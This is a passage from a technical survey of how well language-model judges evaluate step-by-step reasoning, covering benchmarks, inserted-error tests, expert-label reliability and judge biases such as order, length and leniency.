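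The reply shows that agreement between the trace and its answer influences these judges, but not that it dominates their verdicts, as the researchers conclude. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, making the wrong answer consistent with the trace recovered only 6.5 of the 75 points lost. The model still rejected about three-quarters of the consistent versions, so it probably either solved many of the problems itself or noticed that the calculations no longer worked. Qwen3.6 recovered 20 of its 64 points, so consistency affected its verdicts more. Similarly, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) warns that reasoning can persuade judges instead of helping them verify an answer.

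The judges' ratings of unedited solutions also depended on something besides the answer. Among solutions with right answers, Qwen3.6 approved 94.8% of those from current small models but only 61.6% of those from the older Qwen2.5 models, so checking the answer can't explain the difference. The older models may have made more serious errors, or the style of their solutions may have lowered the judge's approval rate.

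Requiring the judge's approval made little difference to the reported results for newer solvers. With 64 attempts per question, the requirement lowered the score by an average of 4.1 points for newer solvers and 19.7 points for older ones. A question loses credit only if the judge rejects every right answer to it, and newer solvers usually produce dozens of right answers per question.

### Missing, shuffled and circular reasoning

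Wrong numbers are only one way to damage a solution. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 solutions that keep the right answer but have one of four flaws:

- **Missing premise.** The question lacks a fact that the solution uses.
- **Missing reasoning.** The solution leaves out an essential step.
- **Shuffled reasoning.** The steps are in a random order.
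- **Circular reasoning.** The solution asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

Nine reasoning models graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. The instructions included examples of how to mark down missing premises and shuffled steps. GPT-5 gave a grade below 3 to only 51.6% of the flawed solutions, and o1 to 25.2%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, marked down 83.4%. The same models gave full marks to at least 90.5% of sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of solutions with both wrong reasoning and a wrong answer.

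A test that paired sound reasoning with right answers and flawed reasoning with wrong ones would therefore have made all nine judges look excellent. Their scores fell when flawed reasoning came with a right answer, but the flaws were also different. Solutions with wrong answers contained mistakes such as bad arithmetic or a misread question, which may be easier to spot than a missing step.

A further experiment comes closer to isolating the answer's effect. The researchers took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected 50% to 87% of them. When the researchers copied only the internal activity produced by the wrong answer into a run with the right answer, 52% to 86% of the verdicts reversed. The answer therefore strongly affected the verdict, but the models may not have found the original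 flaw, since an answer that doesn't follow from the steps is itself a good reason to reject a solution.

The judges' written reasoning suggests how the answer influences them. They often solved the problem themselves, confirmed that the answer matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. In one example, a solution left out a subtraction, and DeepSeek-R1 decided that the student must have done it "internally". The exact frequencies of these behaviours are uncertain because the language model that classified them agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time.

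Some excuses are more defensible than others. In one circular solution, the student argues that there must be 20 trucks because 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. The student doesn't derive the answer but does check it correctly, so a lenient human grader might also have given some credit.

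People also find missing steps hard to notice. In the same study, 195 adults graded solutions to grade-school problems. They marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions that had right answers, but were close to chance when the flaw was missing reasoning. Their overall result isn't directly comparable with the models', because the models also graded solutions to harder competition problems.

Models trained to score steps had similar trouble. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by flagging any solution whose lowest step score was below 0.5. This flagged 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 67.8% of those with right answers. It flagged 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with missing reasoning. The researchers suggest that rollout labels may contribute to these misses, because a strong solver can often fill the gap and still reach the right answer.

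### Deleted steps and invented facts

A judge that rates the steps in a solution may not detect a missing one. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this with solutions to grade-school problems. Some solutions lacked a required calculation, and others contained an invented supporting fact. Four small and medium-sized models judged whether the answer followed.

| Judge | Flagged intact solutions | Flagged after a step was deleted | Flagged with an invented fact |
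|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The three smaller judges treated invented facts and missing steps about equally, and the largest flagged invented facts much more often. Madiraju had wrongly predicted that judges would be more lenient towards invented facts, because in other experiments models readily used them to answer questions. An invented fact is visible in the text, whereas noticing a missing step requires working out what should have been there.

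These pass rates don't prove that the judges accepted invalid reasoning, because Madiraju asked them whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step. If a pencil trace goes from "60 pencils" to "42 remain", the reader can supply the subtraction and the answer still follows, so a judge with that instruction can reasonably pass the trace.

This defence doesn't apply when judges are explicitly asked about completeness. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) had three judges score how fully a trace showed its essential reasoning, from 0 to 4. The average score stayed around 3 even after the researchers deleted 70% of the steps in the middle part of each trace.

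### When judges do find bad steps

Judges can do much better when assessing one clearly faulty step. In another test, Mittal and Arike took 450 sound mathematics traces and replaced one middle step in each with a plausible-looking step that didn't follow. They left the other steps unchanged, so the final answer stayed correct. The judge either assessed a step after seeing only the steps before it, or looked for an inconsistency in the whole trace.

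| Judge | Single step: altered flagged | Single step: original flagged | Whole trace: altered flagged | Whole trace: original flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% |

When the judges rated single steps, they couldn't see the final answer, so their success can't have come from checking it. When they rated whole traces, false alarms rose sharply, and the gap between altered and original traces shrank to between 34 and 54 percentage points. Seeing the answer could have caused this, but false alarms also accumulate over the steps of a whole trace.

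Two differences may explain why the judges did well on whole traces but missed almost every changed number in the CoT-Pass@k audit. The errors in the traces were steps that contradicted the previous step, which are harder to excuse as slips than a single altered digit. The traces were also much shorter, with a median of 13 steps, while the competition solutions in the audit typically ran to more than 12,000 tokens.

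Access to evidence matters too. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, studied records of AI agents carrying out tasks in a simulated hospital system. Ghafouri inserted one error into each of 416 copies of correct records, such as skipping a required laboratory test or multiplying a dose by ten. In many cases the agent's final answer stayed the same. Six judges evaluated the faulty and original records separately, and Ghafouri measured

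paired discrimination = share of pairs with only the faulty record flagged − share with only the original flagged

For errors that left the final answer unchanged, the results with step-by-step instructions were:

| What the judge saw besides the task | Paired discrimination | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Final answer and the agent's actions | 0.46 | 39% |
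| Final answer, actions and the system's responses | 0.81 | 7% |
| All of these and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

The first result has to be about zero, because the faulty and original records look identical to a judge that sees only the answer. The third shows that judges can detect many errors that don't change the answer if they can compare the agent's actions with what the system returned. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help with these errors, and it lowered paired discrimination from 0.68 to 0.59 for errors that did change the answer. Judges can also check a medical record by comparing facts, whereas checking a proof often means working out whether an inference holds.

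### Tests that expose an answer check

Several simple tests can show whether a judge's agreement with outcome labels comes from the steps:

| Test | Sign that the judge is mainly checking the answer |
|---|---|
| Compare a judge that sees the reference answer with the answer-only program | The judge detects flawed traces no better than the program |
| Test the judge only on sound and flawed traces with right answers | Balanced accuracy falls to about 0.5 |
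| Damage a step and keep the final answer | The verdict rarely changes |
| Change the reference answer and keep the trace | The verdict often changes |

The reference swap works only for judges that see a reference answer. A judge that doesn't see one can still solve the problem itself, so researchers need to test it with traces that reach the right answer or with damaged steps.

A judge's ratings of edited traces need to be compared with its ratings of the originals, because a judge that flags everything will seem to catch every inserted error. Without the reference answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed physics traces, but also 92% of the sound ones. Harmless edits can also help show whether judges are reacting to the errors or to any change in the text. Ghafouri checked this by reordering some fields and adding trailing zeros to numbers.

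The inserted errors should also vary in kind and size. A judge that catches a contradictory step may still miss a deleted one, and a changed digit may be too trivial to deserve a penalty. Natural errors avoid this artificiality, but it is hard to collect enough of them. Yeadon and colleagues found only two traces in 237 where the answer was right but the argument for it really failed. Testing with inserted errors takes much less computation. Taşaltı and colleagues' whole set of edited solutions required only about a sixth as many judge tokens as Qwen3.6 used in their main comparison of solvers.

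## How well do judges locate errors that experts have marked?

When checking solutions to olympiad problems, the best judges agree with experts on roughly five steps in six. They are worse at identifying the first faulty step, and most judges miss a third or more of the faulty steps. These results come from comparing judges' verdicts with experts' marks on the steps, not with outcome labels.

### Two ways to score a judge

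In **first-error localisation**, the judge names the earliest step that contains an error, or reports that there is none. Researchers usually score it with balanced F1:

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The balanced F1 is 2ab / (a + b), where a is the share of sound solutions that the judge passes and b is the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step. Suppose experts have marked four solutions as sound and six as flawed. The judge passes three of the sound ones, so a is 0.75. Among the flawed ones, it names the right step in three, names the wrong step in two and passes one, so b is 0.50. The balanced F1 is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.60. The judge flagged five of the six flawed solutions, but only the three in which it named the right step count toward b.

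In the **all-steps test**, the judge gives a verdict on every step, so a becomes the share of correct steps that it passes, and b the share of incorrect steps that it flags. Suppose the test contains the 16-pencil trace, which the judge rated 0.98, 0.06, 0.55 and 0.30, and a sound four-step solution. With a pass mark of 0.5, the judge flags steps 2 and 4 of the trace and passes every step of the sound solution. If steps that build on a mistake count as incorrect, it has passed all five correct steps and flagged two of the three incorrect ones, so its balanced F1 is 0.80. If only the bad subtraction in step 2 counts as incorrect, it has passed six of the seven correct steps and flagged the one incorrect step, so its balanced F1 is 0.92. In first-error localisation, it would score 1.00 on the same two solutions, because step 2 is the first step it flags in the trace and it flags nothing in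 the sound solution.

Balanced F1 is low if either share is low, so a judge can't score well by passing everything or flagging everything. It differs from ordinary F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of errors flagged).

### From *ProcessBench* to *Hard2Verify*

*ProcessBench* was the earlier standard for testing whether a judge can find the first error in a solution. Most of the problems behind its 3,400 solutions had been public for years, so a judge might have learned the answers in training. The solutions are also short. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues found that those for olympiad problems averaged about 760 tokens, compared with 2,000 for solutions in *Hard2Verify*.

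Pandit and colleagues built *Hard2Verify* from 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to them. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent an average of 90 minutes marking each solution and 63 minutes reviewing it. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect. The published rates imply that only 42 solutions had no incorrect step.

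Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest process reward model on *ProcessBench*, scored 78.3 out of 100 there for locating the first error, and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. On *Hard2Verify*, it passed 56% of the error-free solutions and found the first error in 28% of the flawed ones. These percentages match 10 of 18 and 23 of 82, so the score apparently comes from the 100 solutions that the researchers hadn't used to set the model's pass mark. The sample is small, but chance can't explain a fall of 41 points.

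The fall has several possible causes. The problems were harder, the solvers were stronger and the solutions were longer. The marking was also stricter, since a step with too little justification counted as wrong. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The table gives balanced F1 on *Hard2Verify* for some of the 29 models tested.

| Judge | First error | All steps |
|---|---|---|
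| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| o4-mini | 57.6 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 18.4 |

Llama passed 98% of the sound solutions but located the first error in 1% of the flawed ones. It had scored 58.0 on *ProcessBench*. Weaker judges generally failed by marking nearly every step as correct.

Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the score for random guessing, which is correct only for yes-or-no verdicts. When the task is to locate the first error, a judge that passed half of all solutions at random and named a random step in the others would score about 10 on nine-step solutions. The reward model's score of 37.3 is poor, but well above that.

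First-error scores also depend on the prompt. When the researchers asked for a verdict on every step and took the first rejected one as the judge's answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. QwQ-32B had also done worse on *ProcessBench* when asked for a verdict on each step. A prompt that suits one judge can therefore make another look much weaker than it is.

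### Scores for models from 2026

Wang and colleagues tested newer models on the all-steps version of *Hard2Verify*. They also studied panels of judges, but these are the scores for single judges, with 95% intervals:

| Judge | Balanced F1 | Faulty steps flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 ± 2.8 | 83% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 ± 3.7 | 63% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 ± 3.4 | 59% | 79% |
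| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 ± 3.7 | 57% | 81% |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 ± 4.4 | 56% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.4 ± 4.5 | 50% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.3 ± 6.6 | 35% | 92% |

The judges differ mainly in how many errors they find. When Gemma flags a step, it is right more often than GPT-5.4, but it misses about two-thirds of the faulty steps. The reward model scored 35.5 on all steps. Its score of 37.3 is for locating the first error, so it can't be compared with the judges' scores.

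The prompt probably lowered some of these scores. Wang and colleagues told judges to report only specific, well-supported defects and to rate how serious each one was. With the simpler prompt that Pandit and colleagues used, gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6, about nine points higher, while GPT-5.4 scored only 1.4 points higher. Opus 4.6 might therefore be closer to GPT-5.4 than it appears in the table, but Wang and colleagues don't report its score with the simpler prompt.

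Under that simpler prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 and the older GPT-5 scored 85.8. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the newer model showed no clear improvement. Either progress on this task had stalled between the two models, or both were near the highest score possible with imperfect labels.

Judges do worse on the raw reasoning of models that think at length before answering. *DeltaBench* (2025) contains 1,236 traces of this kind of reasoning from mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. People marked the traces by section instead of by step. GPT-5.4 scored 61.8 on DeltaBench and Opus 4.6 scored 58.4.

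Balanced F1 doesn't show how many of a judge's flags are wrong. GPT-5.4 flagged 62.5% of the sections that experts had marked, but only 17% of its flags were correct, so someone checking every flag would find about five false alarms for each real defect. There were so many false alarms because GPT-5.4 also flagged 39% of the unmarked sections, and the published rates imply that there were about eight unmarked sections for each marked one.

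Wang and colleagues told the judge to flag every section that built on an earlier error. The annotators may not have marked all of these sections, which could explain some of those false alarms. The labels also cover sections that are merely unhelpful, which a judge checking only validity should not flag.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on AI-written proofs in research mathematics that two or three mathematicians had refereed. GPT-5.5 had to quote the faulty passage and explain what was wrong with it, whereas *Hard2Verify* gives credit for flagging the right step, whatever reason is given. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors the referees had raised, and 76% of the errors it reported were ones the referees had raised. These percentages are rough because the set has only 16 proofs and 24 errors.

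### Noticing an error and finding it

Experts' labels can be wrong, but researchers who insert an error know exactly where it is. Mittal and Arike's *C2-Faith* is useful because its errors were inserted, although this means it doesn't test judges on natural mistakes. In its whole-trace test, judges also had to name the step that the researchers had altered.

| Judge | Noticed an error | Named the exact step | Came within two steps, when it noticed an error |
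|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 58% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88% | 56% | 81% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 68% | 79% |

Judges noticed an error 26 to 33 percentage points more often than they identified the exact step. Their wrong guesses were usually close to the altered step, so a person who checked a few steps on either side of the guess would often find the error.

On average, all three judges named a step too early, by 0.4 to 1.2 steps. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. False alarms, which were common on the unaltered traces, would also make the named step too early, because a judge that raises one before the altered step doesn't reach the real error. Some of the traces counted in the "noticed" column are therefore probably false alarms, and the judges may have recognised fewer of the inserted errors than the column shows.

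When o4-mini rated single steps, the alterations it caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed. A judge can check a changed number or sign against the previous line, but a false claim in words may still sound reasonable.

### How strict should a judge be?

A judge can score badly because it misses errors or because it objects to sound steps. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of judge under-critical and the second over-critical. Making a judge stricter or more lenient usually reduces one problem and worsens the other.

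A stricter prompt can help a judge locate more errors but also make it reject more sound solutions. On *Hard2Verify*, such a prompt raised the share of flawed solutions in which Qwen3-8B located the first error from 12.8% to 18.0%, and the share of sound solutions it rejected from 6.0% to 21.4%. The balanced F1 still rose from 22.4 to 29.1 because the model had located so few first errors with the original prompt. A developer who needed to keep sound solutions might prefer the original prompt despite its lower score.

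Zhou and colleagues also changed strictness by altering the judge's internal activity. Qwen3-8B writes roughly one paragraph for each step it checks and separates paragraphs with a blank line. The researchers collected cases in which the model sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected the same wrong step. They measured its activity at the blank line before each verdict and took the average difference between rejections and acceptances. Adding this difference while the model checked new solutions made it stricter, and a similar adjustment made it more lenient. At the most effective settings, the stricter adjustment reduced missed errors on competition problems by 33%, and the more lenient one reduced wrongful rejections by 57%.

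The adjustment changed the judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The unadjusted judge repeated the mistake and approved the step, but the stricter, adjusted judge recalculated and got x + 59. This suggests that a judge's leaning towards accepting or rejecting a step is partly set before it writes its check.

Applying the same adjustment to every solution still reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict whether each solution was correct, and made the judge stricter on solutions that were probably wrong and more lenient on those that were probably correct. On *Hard2Verify*, this raised the score of FARE-20B, a model trained to evaluate other models' output, from 41.5 to 51.1. FARE-20B located more errors and accepted more sound solutions. However, the classifier may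 rely partly on whether the final answer looks right. If so, it would make the judge more lenient towards solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, which are already hard to catch.

Strong models are also sensitive to how strict the instructions are. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had judges accept or reject whole proofs that experts had graded. A strict step-by-step prompt reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected correct proofs. The researchers suggest that a judge checking each step separately can miss how the proof's overall structure resolves an apparent inconsistency.

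The same study gives two reasons why judges miss errors. Sometimes a judge repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it, and sometimes it fills a gap in the proof with its own argument. One prompt made use of this gap-filling by telling the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Judges found 108 of 140 errors with the strictest prompt and 137 with 12 prompts combined. But GPT-5 Mini had identified the 140 errors, so these counts are less reliable than a comparison with expert labels. With prompts designed to find errors, judges also wrongly rejected up to 37% of correct proofs.

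### Where an error starts and where it shows

A mistake may become obvious only in a later step. Suppose a solver writes 60 − 18 = 43 in the pencil problem, then divides by 3 and concludes that each cup holds 14⅓ pencils. A judge may flag the division because a third of a pencil makes no sense, although the error is in the subtraction. In first-error localisation, the judge gets no credit, even though it has found a real consequence of the mistake.

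*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing such symptoms to their source. The method checks whether each step follows from the ones before it and whether it supports the next one. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the method splits that part of the trace into smaller pieces and checks it again. It then lists up to five possible sources of the error, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. The model uses these results to choose the likely source.

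On the short grade-school solutions from *ProcessBench*, the method located 0 to 5.8 percentage points more of the errors than a method that checks only forwards, but it passed fewer sound solutions with three of the four models tested. These effects nearly cancelled, so looking backwards made little difference to balanced F1, which changed by between −0.2 and +1.1 points when calculated from the published rates.

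The method helped more on long chains of additions with inserted errors. With two levels of addition, it scored slightly below the forward method (98.4% against 99.4%), but with eight levels it scored higher (56.5% against 46.6%). This fits the idea that symptoms mislead judges more when a mistake has many steps to spread through. In medical reasoning, the method located 8 to 15 percentage points more of the inserted errors but passed 2 to 11 points fewer sound traces, so part of that gain may come from judging more strictly.

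A judge can also mark a correct early step as wrong because a later step misuses it. In one olympiad solution, the solver proved that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as proof of a stronger claim, that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. Barkallah and colleagues make such misuse easier to find by having a model rewrite the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The judge checks one module at a time and can compare its premises with what the solver proved earlier.

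On the refereed research proofs, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with this method, up from 54%, with almost no change in precision. These proofs contain only 24 errors, so the gain is about three more errors found.

### How reliable are the expert labels?

Experts often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. If each annotator finds the true first error with probability p, and two annotators never choose the same wrong step, they agree with probability p². The 43% agreement in Yeadon and colleagues' small pilot then gives p ≈ 0.66, so even a perfect judge would match an annotator only about two-thirds of the time. Discussion and review should improve the labels, but Pandit and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed.

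Labelling mistakes also limit all-steps scores. If annotators had mislabelled a random 10% of the steps in *Hard2Verify*, a perfect judge would score about 89. GPT-5's 85.8 would then be close to the maximum, and further improvements in judges would be hard to see.

Many benchmarks, including *ProcessBench*, leave out disputed solutions. Barkallah and colleagues started with 39 refereed proofs, dropped those from one error-prone system, and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed about overall quality, which left 16. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the scores are weaker evidence of how well a judge handles borderline cases, where its help might be most useful.

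Some errors don't belong to any one step, such as when a proof covers positive and negative numbers but omits zero. Annotators for *Hard2Verify* mark the final conclusion as wrong when a whole case is missing. A judge that instead flags the step where the solver divided the problem into cases has found the same flaw but gets no credit for locating it.

Experts also need a policy on whether to count exploration and corrected slips as errors. A judge that flags a slip the solver immediately corrected has rejected a sound solution if the experts excuse such slips, and a judge that passes the solution has missed an error if they don't. In one trace that Wang and colleagues examined, the solver stated a rule too strongly and corrected it in the next step, and their judges still recorded a minor defect.

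*Hard2Verify* largely avoids this problem because the solvers had to write finished proofs. The problem matters more for raw reasoning, where solvers try ideas and abandon them. Experts could record separately whether a step is false, whether the solver later corrected it, and whether the final answer depends on it. Researchers could then score judges under different rules for what counts as an error and see whether their ranking changes.

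Some labels are also incomplete. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a specific result. This took little expert time, but the authors may not have noticed or announced every mistake, so a judge that finds a new one is counted as raising a false alarm. The 109 known errors are still useful for measuring how often judges miss mistakes. GPT-5.4 mini failed to find about 40% of them, even after eight runs per paper.

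### What the expert test adds and what it costs

Comparing ratings with expert labels rewards a judge for finding errors in solutions that reach the right answer, while the outcome test penalizes it for doing so. The two tests can therefore disagree. The Qwen team found that they ranked sources of training labels in opposite orders. Expert labels can also be used to check whether a judge locates the error in the right step, and to test judges on proofs and other open-ended problems, which have no final answer that a program can check. Such problems make up 78.5% of *Hard2Verify*.

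The main drawback of expert marking is the time it takes. Experts spent 500 hours on *Hard2Verify*, and the scores in Wang and colleagues' table still have margins of error of roughly three to seven points. Halving those margins would require about four times as many solutions, or about 2,000 hours of work.

Expert labels also become less useful as solvers improve. Pandit and colleagues found that judges caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than errors from the two stronger solvers. A judge that catches an older model's errors may miss a newer model's, so researchers need new solutions from the models they want to check.

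Researchers who can collect only a few expert labels should concentrate them on traces with right answers if they want to know whether a judge recognises flawed reasoning, since a wrong answer already signals a faulty step. They need expert labels on traces with wrong answers too if they want to know whether the judge can locate errors.

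## What biases and instabilities affect the ratings?

Having a judge rate the same step repeatedly shows how stable its ratings are, but doesn't reveal an error it makes every time. Most of the evidence on such errors comes from verdicts on whole answers, so applying it to step ratings involves some guesswork.

### Bias and unreliability

Suppose a step deserves a rating of 0.9. One judge rates it five times and gives 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. Another gives 0.6 every time. The first judge is unreliable, but its average is right. The second is perfectly repeatable and biased, because it is always 0.3 too low. The average squared error combines the two problems:

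mean squared error = bias² + variance

This gives 0.008 for the first judge and 0.09 for the second, so the repeatable judge is much worse.

The two problems also affect the outcome test differently. Suppose right traces score 0.3 higher on average than wrong ones, and scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Change to the judge | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
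| Random error added to each score (standard deviation 0.2) | 0.77 |
| The same random error, averaged over four ratings | 0.83 |
| Every trace scored 0.1 too high | 0.86 |
| Only wrong traces scored 0.1 too high | 0.76 |

Averaging repeated ratings removes much of the random error but doesn't reduce the bias in the last row, which could arise if a judge gave longer solutions higher ratings and the wrong solutions were longer.

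Small instabilities add up over a trace. If a judge repeats each yes-or-no step verdict 95% of the time, independently, it will repeat all its verdicts on only 36% of 20-step traces. One reversed verdict barely changes the share of passing steps, but it can move the minimum step score from 1 to 0.

### Repeatable judges with a strong position bias

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks in which the judge's task is mostly to choose the better of two answers. To measure position bias, they showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%.

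The most repeatable judge in the study, Qwen 3 8B, was also among the least trustworthy. Its repeatability was 0.992 out of 1, but it had the largest position bias, at 0.192, which means one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

The researchers ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic, so high repeatability is unsurprising. They cite earlier studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. Repeatability figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

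The judges' rankings also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which compares verdicts with people's preferences between chat answers, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise objectively correct answers. Part of this drop reflects how closely judges scored on MT-Bench, where Cohen's kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is closer to the task of rating reasoning, but it tests judgments of whole answers rather than individual steps.

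Norman and colleagues also warn that simple agreement overstates how reliable judges are. On MT-Bench, agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but that can't explain all of it. If two raters would agree a third of the time by chance, as they assume, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The agreement figure also leaves out pairs that people called a tie, which may account for much of the remaining gap.

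### How the biases could enter step ratings

| Bias | Possible effect on step ratings | What the studies cited here tested |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The judge favours whichever step or solution it sees first | Pairs of whole answers |
| Length | Wordy steps get higher ratings than concise ones | Pairs of whole answers |
| Leniency | Doubtful or incomplete steps pass | Steps, whole answers, and total marks from step-by-step marking schemes |
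| Favouring one's own outputs | The judge passes errors in its own model's traces that it would flag in others | No direct test |
| Favouring stronger models | Well-presented steps from a strong solver pass even when they are wrong | Pairs of whole solutions |

### Order

The order in which candidates are shown matters when a judge compares steps in pairs, as in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, or whole solutions, as in the Qwen team's knockout, but not when it rates one step at a time. If the program always shows the earlier solution first, a judge that favours the first position gives that solution an advantage in every comparison. Randomising the order turns this bias into noise. Showing both orders and counting a reversal as a tie removes most of the bias but requires twice as many comparisons.

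The order of the answers seems to affect judges most when they are unsure. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the median judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench when the order changed, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's reversal rate rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on JudgeBench, reversed fewer verdicts there than on MT-Bench. In a knockout, order would therefore cause the most harm when two plausible solutions disagree, which is when a good judge is most useful.

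A step's place in the trace could also affect its rating, which may be partly why Mittal and Arike's judges tended to name a step too early.

### Length

According to Norman and colleagues, research from 2023 attributed 20–40% of the variation in verdicts to effects such as length. But for all 21 judges they studied, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, which would explain only about 0.01% of the variation.

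These correlations are surprisingly small. With MT-Bench's 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of around 0.02 if length had no influence. The calculation may therefore cancel out part of the effect, perhaps when it combines the two orders of each pair. The researchers limit the finding to one set of instructions, and they switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it.

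A more direct test is to lengthen an answer without improving it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) did this by adding a fixed passage of harmless padding. Its measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for four versions of MiniMax's M2 model. These numbers aren't on the same scale as the correlations, but they show that length still influenced fairly recent judges.

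The same test would work for steps. Researchers could have a judge rate "60 − 18 = 42" and then a version that explains the subtraction in three sentences. If the instructions asked only about validity, a higher rating for the longer version would show a length bias. Adding more steps has a separate effect, because it changes the combined score even if the judge has no preference about length.

### Leniency

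*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of whole answers, with the reference answer supplied. In 60–65% of their mistakes, the three best judges accepted a wrong answer. Because right answers are usually more common than wrong ones, a judge may be much more likely to accept a given wrong answer than to reject a given right one. If 80% of answers were right, and a judge made mistakes on 10% of all answers and 62% of those mistakes were accepting a wrong answer, it would accept 31% of wrong answers and reject about 5% of right ones.

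Faulty labels may account for some of this apparent leniency. The researchers' program marked a solution as wrong whenever it couldn't extract an answer from it, so a judge that understood and accepted the solution would be counted as lenient. This problem may have affected the results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Six judges with between 4 and 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on it, which suggests that something other than their ability set the limit.

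When judges award marks, they can also be lenient about errors they have noticed. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' exam answers and had four models mark them using a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The best judge matched the expert's mark exactly on 38% of answers and was at least two marks out on 26%. A second person who marked 50 of the answers matched the first expert on 82% of them and was never two marks out.

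An AI judge can infer the reasoning from the answer. One student had to find a triangle's area and wrote that all three sides were 3 "by the Law of Cosines", without showing the algebra, and got the area right. Gemini 3 Pro gave full marks, 14 out of 14, because it treated the statement as implying that the student had done the working. The expert gave 9 because the solution omitted several steps that the marking scheme required.

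In another answer, Gemini 3 Pro identified a major error in simplifying a trigonometric function but gave 11 marks where the expert gave 2. Mao and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate large disagreements, so the examples don't show how often the judge was too generous. But they do show that a judge can notice an error and still misjudge how serious it is. Rating a step from 1 to 5 requires the judge to decide how serious an error is, unlike a yes-or-no verdict on validity.

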